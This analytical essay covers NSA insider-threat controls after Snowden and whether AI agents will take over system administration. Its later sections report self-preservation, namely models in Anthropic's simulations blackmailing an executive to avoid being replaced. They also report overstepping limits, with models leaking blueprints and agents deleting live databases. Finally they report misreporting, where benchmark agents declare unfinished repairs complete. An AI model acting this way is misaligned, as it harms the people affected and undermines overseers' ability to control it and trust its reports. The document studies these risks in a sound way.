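Britain went furthest in legalising what Snowden had revealed. GCHQ had relied on older, broadly worded statutes that gave the public little idea of what the agency did. In February 2015 the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies ruled that GCHQ's access to the NSA's data had been unlawful until December 2014, because the rules governing it had been secret.

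The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 set out the British intelligence agencies' powers openly. It allows them to intercept communications and hack equipment in bulk, and to hold large databases about people, most of whom are of no interest to them. Each warrant needs approval from a minister and then a senior judge. The government can also require internet companies to keep records for up to a year of the services each customer connects to.

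Some of this would have happened without the leaks. The government had tried to pass a law on internet records in 2012, and a temporary law on keeping communications data was due to expire at the end of 2016. The open admission of bulk powers and the role for judges owe much more to Snowden's leaks. Privacy campaigners nevertheless regard the act as a defeat, because Parliament examined the surveillance and then approved nearly all of it.

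The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's courts, reached a similar compromise. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, campaigners and journalists challenged the older British system. The court's Grand Chamber ruled on 25 May 2021 that the system had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. It identified three main defects:

- No body independent of the government approved the warrants.
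- Applications for warrants did not describe the categories of selectors that analysts would use.
- Analysts could use selectors tied to a particular person without prior approval inside the agency.

But the judges held that bulk interception does not in itself breach human rights, provided there are safeguards at every stage. By then the 2016 act had corrected the first defect.

The act also gave Britain a way to counter the encryption that companies had adopted. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted iCloud data. In response, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new customers in Britain.

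## Did the NSA replace its administrators with machines?

Two months after the first Snowden story, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced that the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90 percent and giving much of their work to machines. No public record shows that the agency made this cut. Pentagon auditors reported in 2016 that the number of people with privileged access to the NSA's systems had been rising, and that the agency no longer had the list needed to prove a cut.

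### The rules that followed Manning's leak

President Obama responded to Manning's leak with *Executive Order 13587* (2011). Every agency that used classified networks had to put a senior official in charge of protecting them, run a programme to detect insider threats and assess its own compliance each year. The order covered contractors as well as government staff. The White House said the new structure came from a committee formed after the WikiLeaks disclosures.

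The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The task force had a year to write minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. It could not examine another agency's systems without first consulting the head of that agency, and the order barred it from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing.

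In November 2012 Obama issued the standards, which required agencies to monitor what people did on classified networks and to train staff to recognise insider threats. By then Snowden had been copying files in bulk for months. The order had also made Alexander, as the NSA's director, jointly responsible with the Secretary of Defense for the technical standards that protect classified networks across the government. His own agency was slow to apply those rules, and its Hawaii site still lacked the latest monitoring software.

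### The 90 percent plan

Alexander announced the cut on 8 August 2013 at a cybersecurity conference in New York. The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013), a reprinted Reuters report. He said the agency had been using people to transfer data and secure networks, "doing things that machines are probably better at doing", and that automation would make the networks faster, more secure and easier to defend. The NSA said it had begun automating this work before Snowden's leaks, and that the leaks had sped it up.

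The Washington Times (2013) reported that the NSA would cut the posts over the coming years. Alexander did not say whether the administrators would lose their jobs or move to other work.

The machines were to be part of a shared cloud, a pool of computers that many offices use in place of their own servers. Alexander called it a "thin virtual cloud structure", according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers*, but gave few details. He had explained the idea more fully that June in *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander* (Alexander, 2013), when asked how American forces could share networks with allies. He said every piece of data would carry a tag. Each person's key would open only the data they were entitled to see, and everything else would stay encrypted. He warned that this would take time.

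Encryption of this kind could have hindered Snowden more than a cut in staff would have, because an administrator can move encrypted files without reading them. But someone still has to issue the keys and decide which tags each key opens, and that person becomes the new privileged user.

Automating much of the work was realistic. Companies were already automating file transfers and updates like those Snowden had handled. One reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog described a project in which engineers specified a network of 42 workstations and 7 routers in under three pages. Software turned this specification into about 200 pages of settings for the individual machines, and the engineers made every later change in the short version.

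### The two-person rule

Alexander also introduced a two-person rule, which required an administrator to have a second authorised person present for certain sensitive work. The armed forces have long used the same principle for nuclear weapons. At the NSA it covered entry to server rooms and access to some of the data. The agency also restricted the use of thumb drives.

Schneier estimated in his August 2013 essay *Protecting Against Leakers* that the two-person rule can double personnel costs. The rule also fitted badly with the plan to cut staff, because 100 remaining administrators working in pairs would make only 50 teams to do the work of 1,000 people.

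The second person also has to understand what the first is doing, which is harder when the first is administering a computer system than when they are counting money. An administrator can copy a thousand files in a few seconds with a command that may look much like one for a routine backup. The people who questioned Snowden about his copying had the same difficulty.

### What a smaller staff does to the odds

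A simple calculation shows why Alexander wanted fewer administrators. Suppose each one has a 0.05 percent chance of leaking in any year, and that each person's decision is independent of everyone else's. The figure is invented. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.9995 multiplied by itself once for each administrator, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak:

- With 1,000 administrators: 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39 percent a year
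- With 100 administrators: 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 5 percent a year

On these assumptions, the NSA would expect a leak about every two years with the larger staff and every 20 years with the smaller one.

The calculation covers the number of leaks but not their size. If the 1,000 administrators had each looked after a different thousandth of the files, the remaining 100 would each look after ten times as many. Leaks would be a tenth as common but could be ten times as large, in which case the average number of files lost each year would not change. If every administrator could already open nearly everything, the cut would reduce the average loss by 90 percent. The NSA in 2013 was between these extremes, since Snowden could open a great deal but needed a colleague's digital certificate for some files.

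It also leaves out the people who run the automation. If the NSA needed 200 engineers to write and maintain the new software, and each was as likely to leak as an administrator, there would be 300 potential leakers and the yearly chance of a leak would be about 14 percent. Some of the engineers might also have wider access than the administrators they replaced. A program that backs up every server has to be able to read or copy every server, and anyone who can change its instructions can use that access. Another reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that most automation packages let their operators run any command.

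The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A programme that troubles one administrator's conscience may trouble others, and a threat to dismiss nine-tenths of the staff gives many people a grievance at once.

The two-person rule could reduce the risk without cutting the number of administrators, though it would be harder to pay for. If the second person caught four out of five thefts, the chance of a successful leak among 1,000 administrators would fall from 39 percent to about 10 percent.

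Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, objected that "computerized systems require trusted people to administer them". He thought that an agency with the NSA's computing power would always need thousands of administrators, and that some of them would be whistleblowers. Two weeks later, in *Protecting Against Leakers*, he agreed that the best defence was to need fewer trusted people, but called the NSA's administrators a tiny part of the problem because as many as four million people held Top Secret clearances. The official count in October 2012 was only about 1.4 million, but his main point still holds, since Manning did not need to be an administrator to take what she took.

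### The Pentagon's audit

Congress told the Pentagon's inspector general to check whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden had exploited. The inspector general finished the audit on 29 August 2016, and the government released a heavily redacted version in June 2017.

After the leak, the NSA drew up 40 security measures under the name Secure the Net. Its director wanted them all finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told the intelligence committees that it had completed 34. The auditors tested seven that they considered especially important, all about privileged users. They visited NSA sites in Maryland, Texas and Utah and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University, but did not visit Hawaii.

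Two-stage authentication requires an administrator to prove their identity in two separate ways, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. A data transfer agent is someone allowed to move data on or off a system using removable media, such as a thumb drive.

| Measure | Result by 2016 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model of system administration | Done | Levels of access that depended on the tasks an administrator had to do |
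| Assess the number of system administrators | Done | The NSA also removed privileged access from people who did not need it |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done | Some high-risk administrators were not covered |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effectively done | The software did not cover everyone with privileged access |
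| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively done | The number kept rising after the NSA made users reapply |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effectively done | The number rose steadily after March 2014 |

The NSA had made the most progress on measures it could complete by writing a policy or making a list. The three measures it failed to carry out effectively would have done the most to limit or expose someone like Snowden.

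Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, called the agency's progress "a good news story" in his reply. He said no measure could remove the danger completely, and that the NSA's work changed daily with world events. His deputy had told the auditors that the agency was more concerned with acting than with assessing particular risks and planning how to reduce them. That was understandable in the summer of 2013, when another insider might have been copying files, but it is a weaker excuse for waiting until April 2016 to assess the risks.

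### Did the number of administrators fall?

Press accounts of the audit seemed to disagree. According to FCW's *Watchdog*, the NSA had "culled" its system administrators. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quoted a *New York Times* report that the agency had failed to "meaningfully reduce" its privileged users.

FCW and the *Times* were describing different things. The auditors confirmed that the NSA had taken privileged access away from people who did not need it, which is probably what FCW meant, but the released text does not give the number of administrators who remained. The *Times* was counting all privileged users, a broader group that includes network administrators and others with special rights. An agency can close many privileged accounts in one summer and still have more such accounts three years later.

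Between July and September 2013, the NSA removed privileged access from one group of users and required them to reapply with a justification, but it did not do the same for the rest. Once people began to re-enrol, the total rose consistently, and the auditors tracked it until May 2016. They criticised the NSA for treating its 2013 count as proof of a reduction rather than as the starting point for one.

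The NSA also had no reliable earlier count for comparison. In June 2013 it had told the Office of the Director of National Intelligence how many privileged users it had. Officials later told the auditors that the number came from a manually updated spreadsheet, which they no longer had. The auditors found that the NSA could support neither its starting figure nor its target, and censors blacked out both numbers.

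The NSA also kept its list of data transfer agents by hand, and the list had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's leak. In January 2014 the agency made everyone who wanted to be an agent apply. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of how many agents it had, and counted the difference as a reduction. It then approved more agents over the following year.

Marcy Wheeler, who writes emptywheel, suspected that someone might have made the lists unavailable on purpose, either to hide how many people had Snowden's kind of access or to protect a foreign spy. No public evidence supports this, and carelessness is enough to explain a lost spreadsheet. But without the lists, nobody can check Alexander's promise. The NSA may have cut its 1,000 or so system administrators sharply while giving privileged access to people with other titles. If so, the cut would have done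 little for security, because the danger comes from the access.

### After 2016

The auditors called on the NSA to manage the keys to its server racks properly, extend two-stage authentication and monitor all administrators with software, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*. The recommendations are blacked out in the released text.

A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), examined whether the NSA had configured its devices and networks securely against both insiders and outsiders. The public version is redacted. The NSA's own inspector general, Robert Storch, was more open in an unclassified summary in July 2018. Five years after Alexander announced the two-person rule, Storch's office had found that the agency was still not applying it properly in data centres and equipment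 rooms, and was not properly scanning removable media for viruses.

The move to the cloud went ahead. Smithberger said in 2018 that the NSA had moved most of the data it collects and analyses into a classified cloud shared with other intelligence agencies. In 2021 the agency chose Amazon for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and chose it again in 2022 after Microsoft protested. An agency that uses a commercial cloud can employ fewer people to look after servers, but it has to trust some of the company's staff.

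### Later leaks by technical insiders

Later cases are a rough test of the controls introduced after Manning and Snowden. The sample is biased because agencies rarely announce the thefts they prevent. The cases also come from several agencies, so they are better evidence about the government's rules than about Alexander's plan.

Harold Martin worked on government computer systems for a series of contractors, including Booz Allen Hamilton, Snowden's last employer. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, two days before the Pentagon's auditors finished their report. He had been taking classified material home for about 20 years, and prosecutors estimated that agents seized 50 terabytes of data from his house, shed and car. Prosecutors never showed that he had given any of it to anyone. He received a nine-year sentence in 2019. Martin began long before the new controls existed, but they failed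 to stop him during the three years after Snowden's disclosures.

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and helped administer the network where his unit developed them. In April 2016, after a dispute with colleagues, his managers removed some of his administrator rights. He restored the system to an earlier state in which he still had them, copied its backups and deleted records of what he had done. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. The CIA's review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that nobody was monitoring users' activity on that network when he took the files. Obama's standards had by then required such monitoring for more than three years. In 2024, a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and for possessing images of child abuse.

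**Jack Teixeira** maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job required a Top Secret clearance but did not require him to read the intelligence on the systems. In 2022 and 2023 he posted secrets about the war in Ukraine and other subjects on Discord, a chat service. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he photographed printed documents. His superiors caught him taking notes on classified material in September 2022 and told him to stop, but he kept his access until the leak became public. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and he was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024. The Air Force disciplined 15 people after finding that some members of his unit had deliberately failed to report what they knew. A supervisor who acted on the first warning sign would have helped more in this case than better software.

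Nathan Laatsch was a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. According to prosecutors, he wrote to a friendly foreign government in March 2025 offering classified information, because he disagreed with the Trump administration. After a tip, an FBI agent posed as an official of that government. Prosecutors say Laatsch copied secrets onto notepaper at his desk over several days, hid the pages in his clothing and later left a thumb drive for the agent in a Virginia park. Agents arrested him that May. Restrictions on thumb drives at work could not have stopped him from taking handwritten notes out of the office, and his job had taught him what the monitoring software looked for.

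## Will AI agents be given administrators' jobs early?

AI agents are AI systems that use software tools and accounts to carry out tasks on their own. By late 2026 they were doing parts of an administrator's job, and at least one large cloud operator let them repair its network within set limits without asking anyone first. There is no public evidence that any agent holds an administrator's full rights on a classified network.

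The automation Keith Alexander promised in 2013 relied largely on scripts, which repeat steps an engineer has written in advance. An AI agent can read an unfamiliar error message, work out a likely cause and try a repair. Agents could therefore automate much more of an administrator's job, but they do some parts of it far better than others.

### Repairing outages

Researchers have tested agents heavily on fixing outages. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) broke working copies of business software in 20 ways and gave each agent an hour to repair the damage while simulated users kept the system busy. An attempt passed only if the service recovered, the repair lasted and the agent made only permitted changes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing about 64 percent of attempts at its strongest setting.

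The agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55 percent of attempts they made every change in the model solution. But 41 percent of those attempts still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. In nearly all the others it failed a safety check, often because it made a further, harmful change after fixing the fault. On tasks with several faults, agents that had made only some of the necessary changes reported the job as complete in 549 of 595 cases, which makes it hard to leave them unsupervised.

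Letting the models reason for longer raised pass rates only slightly, from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest, and more than doubled the average cost of an attempt. An attempt still cost only about $1 to $6 on average, depending on the model.

Few of these tests have been given to people, so it is hard to know what score would be good enough. DBA-Bench, a database-repair test from July 2026 that Fu and colleagues cite, is an exception. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of its scenarios, and the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent.

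### Monitoring, permissions, backups and physical work

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on watching over a system continuously. About 60 faults arrived over an hour, with roughly six active at any moment, and the agent got a turn every two minutes to read the alerts and act. It earned a third of a point for linking a fault to the right alerts, a third for naming the cause and a third for repairing the fault before it ended by itself. Each stage counted only if the agent had completed the earlier ones.

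The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely from the first two stages. A rule-based program with no AI repaired the most faults in time, 2.4 percent. Several agents left users worse off than if nobody had done anything.

The test was deliberately harsher than a normal hour, and Tian and colleagues used cheaper models, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest agents can do. It is a better guide to the likely order of adoption. Agents can sort alerts and suggest causes well before anyone should rely on them to act.

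AI agents have been tested less on managing accounts and permissions. Three of the *Incident-Arena* tasks combined broken database permissions with a second fault, and the ten models together passed between 33 and 49 percent of their attempts at these tasks. The easiest way to clear a "permission denied" error is to grant far too much access, so any repair that did this counted as a failure. A busy human administrator may take the same shortcut, and nobody may notice for years.

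The best evidence on storage and recovery comes from *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents root access, meaning complete control of a machine. The 12 tasks included recovering damaged disk arrays and databases. The best of 18 combinations of agent and model completed 77.8 percent of attempts perfectly. Across all 18, agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9 percent of those on whether the repair would last, and only 38.9 percent of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The tasks tested recovery after a failure, but not the routine work of checking month after month that backups can be restored.

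Gao and colleagues also had agents switch machines off and on through a remote-control interface. That covers some work that once required going to the server room, but a person still has to replace a failed disk or lay a cable. On isolated networks, someone also has to carry data in on removable media, a job the NSA tried to restrict after Snowden's disclosures.

### Agents on a live cloud network

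The most detailed account of agents at work on a live network is *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) by Malik, who works on networking for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The network had more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Agents resolved 96.6 percent of "qualified" incidents without human help, and the average repair time for incidents they handled fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes. Over six months, the number of incident categories they handled rose from 12 to 47. Malik reports that they caused no serious incidents.

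These are the operator's own figures, and Microsoft sells AI agents for this kind of work. The 96.6 percent covers only the types of incident that engineers had approved for agents, not all incidents. But the result is far better than the benchmark scores.

The limits Microsoft placed on the agents probably explain much of the difference. According to *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs and can affect only a limited number of devices. The system saves a device's settings before the agent changes them, and restores them if later health checks fail. It sends unfamiliar incidents to people. If agents fail too often at one type of incident, they automatically lose the authority to handle it alone. Most of the benchmark tasks, by contrast, gave an agent an unfamiliar fault and no way to hand it over to a person.

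### What has happened to administrators' jobs?

Employment data show little sign so far that agents are replacing administrators. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that the number of network and computer systems administrators would fall by about 4 percent between 2024 and 2034. Some of this slow decline would happen without agents, because companies that move to commercial clouds run fewer servers of their own.

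Malik says the agents freed 40 percent of on-call engineers' time, which they then spent improving the network. He also found that engineers who had built careers on troubleshooting resisted the change. He recommends presenting their new role as teaching and governing AI systems.

Some employers have deliberately avoided making agents compete with human administrators. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes an operations team's agent that makes a first assessment of each support ticket and follows procedures written by staff. The team designed it to encourage people to share what they know, which they might not do if they expected the agent to take their jobs.

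Jobs could still disappear without layoffs, because an employer that frees 40 percent of its engineers' time can stop replacing those who leave.

### The pressure to patch faster

System administration suits agents in several ways. Most of the work is digital, and the commands, logs and settings are text. A test can often show whether a repair has worked. Systems also fail at night and on holidays, when people are expensive to employ and slow to respond.

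For intelligence agencies, the most urgent reason in 2026 to give AI agents administrators' jobs early is the need to install patches, which are updates that fix security flaws. AI has made flaws much faster to find. In August, Roger Greenwell, the chief information officer of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, said adversaries were using widely available AI tools to find weaknesses in American systems. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks*, Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, expected agencies to be "surging patches for at least two years".

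Three months later, on 17 November, an internal system that NSA staff use to share classified information went down, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Jay Clayton, by then the Director of National Intelligence, and other sources in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* attributed the outage to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Officials said they did not suspect a cyberattack and that the agency's most important capabilities kept working, according to Outlook India's *'When You're Big And Powerful, Things Happen'* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November. Clayton warned of more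 "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service", according to Francis's *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (2026).

Officials have not publicly said whether AI found the PHP flaws, or whether a person or a program installed the patches. The outage is a reason for more help with patching, but an agent that only installed patches faster would cause more failures like this one and the server crash Snowden caused in 2012. An agent that first tested each patch on a copy of the system could prevent some of these failures.

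Cossa also warned that automated systems can make thousands of changes in a short time. He concluded that agencies will also have to automate parts of the review process, because people could not keep up. Edacheril Mathew, the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief information officer, said at the same conference that about 600 organisations connect to JWICS, the intelligence agencies' Top Secret network. A bad change by one system could therefore affect many others.

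### Agents that damaged live systems

In April 2026 an AI coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion threw the business into chaos for 30 hours. The company later recovered the data.

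The agent had been working on a test version of the system. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent could use an access token whose broad permissions also covered the live system. The hosting company let a single command delete the storage without confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same place as the data. A careless employee with that token could have done the same damage, but would probably have taken longer than the agent's nine seconds.

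Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes by itself, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. It argued that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have done the same.

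The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The *Financial Times* reported that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that Amazon did not require a second person to review the tools' changes until after the incidents. If so, someone had given an agent more access than it needed, which is what Amazon meant by misconfigured controls.

In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

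News reports cannot show how often such accidents happen, because nobody reports the cases in which an agent deletes the right file. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured agents' tendency to cause them. The study used 69 routine tasks, such as deleting old software branches or restarting a service, with 32 versions of the instructions for each. Some versions were exact, while others used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several things. The agents could act without asking for confirmation.

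When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than they should have in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, depending on the model and software. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system did little to restrain them. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so these are not error rates for ordinary work. But administrators do receive vague requests, and much of their skill is knowing when to check with the sender.

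### AI on the Pentagon's networks

The obstacles are greater on secret networks, where an official has to accredit new software before anyone can run it. This is awkward for AI models, which their makers replace every few months. Even so, the Pentagon had put models on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which carry classified information, by June 2026, according to government statements and press reports collected in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

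The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users. Staff could build their own agents on it and use them with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The NSA was reportedly using AI models that few other customers had, mainly to scan systems for exploitable flaws. AI therefore has access to much sensitive material, but it can read documents and look for flaws without the right to change other people's permissions.

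Official guidance has been cautious about giving agents more access. On 30 April 2026, the NSA and other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NSA, 2026). They warned that a break-in does more damage when an agent has too many privileges, and that it can be hard to trace who is accountable for what an agent does. They recommended introducing agents gradually, with close monitoring and human oversight.

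Cossa described the difficulty more bluntly at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference on 10 August, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Zero trust is a security approach in which a network keeps checking every user and device, even those already inside, and he said agents had turned it "on its head". Agencies had been moving towards least privilege, he said, but were now giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently".

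Cossa wanted to solve this problem, and he did not say that the agencies had given up on least privilege. He proposed a common identity system that would give each agent something like a birth certificate, along with finely graded permissions. The government had no such system across its agencies in August, and his office planned to begin pilots that autumn.

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, all at the Army Cyber Institute, judged that agents could not yet meet the demands of real operations, but assumed that they would become part of daily cyber operations in the near future. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, wants networks that can detect an intrusion within minutes and increasingly respond by themselves. A system can respond by itself only if it has an administrator's powers to cut off users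 and change settings.

### An assistant or an account of its own?

An agent that helps an administrator is very different from an agent that has an administrator's account. Malik divides the range between them into levels:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Suggest an action for a person to carry out |
| Supervised | Act after a person approves |
| Monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards |
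| Autonomous | Act alone on approved types of problem |
| Self-improving | Also revise its own procedures |

The evidence for the first two levels is strong. Agents diagnose faults quickly and cheaply, and a competent person has a chance to catch their most common mistakes, such as stopping too early or changing the wrong thing. Malik's account is good evidence that the autonomous level can work for common problems on a commercial network, where engineers have set tight limits and can reverse a mistake. The benchmarks and the accidents are evidence against giving an agent broad standing rights. The public record shows AI on classified networks mostly reading, analysing and scanning.

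Patching and routine repairs are likely to be among the first administrators' tasks that agencies give to AI agents, because the work is urgent and engineers can often undo a mistake. Control over accounts and permissions should come much later, because an agent that can change permissions can also remove the limits on itself and on every other agent.

An agency may move from one level to the next without deciding to. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. A person who approves nearly everything is not checking much, and Anthropic responded by letting the agent act with fewer requests. An assistant that works through an administrator's account also has that person's rights, even if nobody decided to make it a privileged user. Cossa's identity system would at least let agencies keep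 a reliable list of agents with such rights, something the NSA lacked for its privileged users in 2013.

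## What would change if AI systems held these posts?

If AI systems held posts like Snowden's, a government could run a secret programme with far fewer people who might talk to the press or refuse to take part. It would also be trusting its secrets to systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. These two worries are hard to address together, because training an AI system never to disclose anything would help protect the secrets but further weaken the check that potential whistleblowers provide.

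### Why leaders need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the AI research group Forethought, makes the broadest version of the first argument. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought calls people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. Replacing these people with AI systems that obeyed only the leader would remove that check.

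Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in government and the armed forces, and does not assume they would be so obedient by default. But leaders have reasons to want loyal systems and the authority to push for them, and in a war or an emergency their orders would receive less scrutiny. The argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. Agents on classified networks in late 2026 still seem mostly to read, analyse and scan, so the argument is still a forecast.

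Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a similar point about ordinary government in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, written when Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, the Department of Government Efficiency, reportedly wanted to replace federal staff with machines. They argue that the number of civil servants and their long service act as "ballast". A president who wants the government to behave differently has to win over or replace tens of thousands of people. With AI staff, a future leader could change the government's behavior "at the press of a button". Schneier and Sanders concede that this could also help an elected government carry out its voters' wishes faster.

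### How strong was the check at the NSA?

The NSA's record suggests that the check was slow and unreliable. Thousands of people probably knew about the programmes Snowden revealed, though nobody seems to have published a count. The NSA had 250 analysts working on Britain's Tempora material alone, and the telephone records programme involved analysts, lawyers, judges and phone company staff. Very few of them spoke, and the news stories of 2005 and 2006 didn't give the courts a document proving whose records the NSA had.

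Refusing to take part achieved even less. ThinThread's developers left the NSA in 2001 after learning how the agency was using their technology, and the surveillance continued.

The arithmetic behind Keith Alexander's plan to cut administrators applies to this check as well. Suppose that 2,000 people knew about the telephone programme during the seven years between the FISA Court's first approval and Snowden's leak. The figure is invented. Together they had 14,000 person-years in which to speak, and one of them gave the press proof. If everyone was equally likely to do so, the expected wait for a leak would be:

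- With 2,000 people: 7 years
- With 200 people: 70 years
- With 20 people: 700 years

One leak is far too little evidence to establish the true rate. But the proportions do not depend on the invented figure.

Replacing administrators could have a larger effect than this, because some people who know about a programme can prove it exists more easily than others. Snowden could copy the files. An analyst who knew about one programme could have described it to a reporter, as earlier sources had, but would have found it harder to show how the whole system worked.

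The NSA's experience is weaker evidence about coups, which are Forethought's main concern. The agency's staff knew that judges had approved the telephone programme, so many of them could honestly believe it was lawful. Soldiers ordered by their commander to surround a parliament would have no such reassurance. Some leaders may also decide against starting a programme because they expect a leak, and nobody can count those cases.

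Disclosure by insiders was a weak check, but it mattered, because without Snowden's disclosures the open courts would probably not have ruled on the telephone programme when they did. It was also a crude check, since it exposed ordinary espionage along with domestic surveillance. Trusting so many people with secrets also made Jack Teixeira's leak possible.

### AI systems as insiders

The second argument takes the security officer's point of view. In their June 2026 memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models with access to classified material belong in the same category as human insiders. Their precedents include Snowden and Manning, as well as spies such as Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who worked for Moscow. The government's definition of an insider requires only authorised access and the ability to do harm with it, intentionally or not, and an AI model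 can meet both conditions.

Most of the government's insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so agencies' programmes for vetting and watching staff may not cover an AI model in the same job. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the model could therefore pose a higher risk. They want agencies to test models in the conditions of each job, keep checking them afterwards and write down which behaviour would end a model's access.

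The memorandum goes too far in calling the risks from human insiders and AI models "functionally indistinguishable". The threat of prison deters many human insiders but cannot deter a model in the same way. A model also has no debts for a foreign spy to exploit. An agency may run thousands of copies of one model, and a fault in one copy is likely to be present in the others, whereas Snowden's decision to leak did not mean that his colleagues would leak too.

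Graves (2026), a professor of intelligence studies, writes in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that a model does not betray anyone for money or ideology but can still occupy an "insider-like position". It may do harm without leaking anything. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers that help draft its key judgements. Such a system would choose which reports to show an analyst first and which to leave out.

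Graves argues that if one of these systems turned out to be unreliable, the agency would have to both replace it and work out which of the agency's past conclusions it had distorted. That would be a new kind of damage assessment, probably harder than counting the files Snowden copied. She also wants agencies to re-examine models periodically, as they do people with clearances.

### Blackmail and leaks in simulations

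The best-known evidence that models might misuse their access comes from simulations. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of 16 models from several AI companies, including its own Claude. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval.

In the main test, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon. It learned from other emails that the executive was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way for Alex to protect its goal. For example, Alex could not contact the people who could have overruled the executive.

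| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

A small addition to the instructions raised Llama's rate to 12 percent. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved.

A second scenario was closer to the Snowden case. Alex worked for a military contractor and had access to secret blueprints. A competitor asked for the blueprints, and some models leaked them. Models in these experiments often misbehaved even when their instructions directly forbade it.

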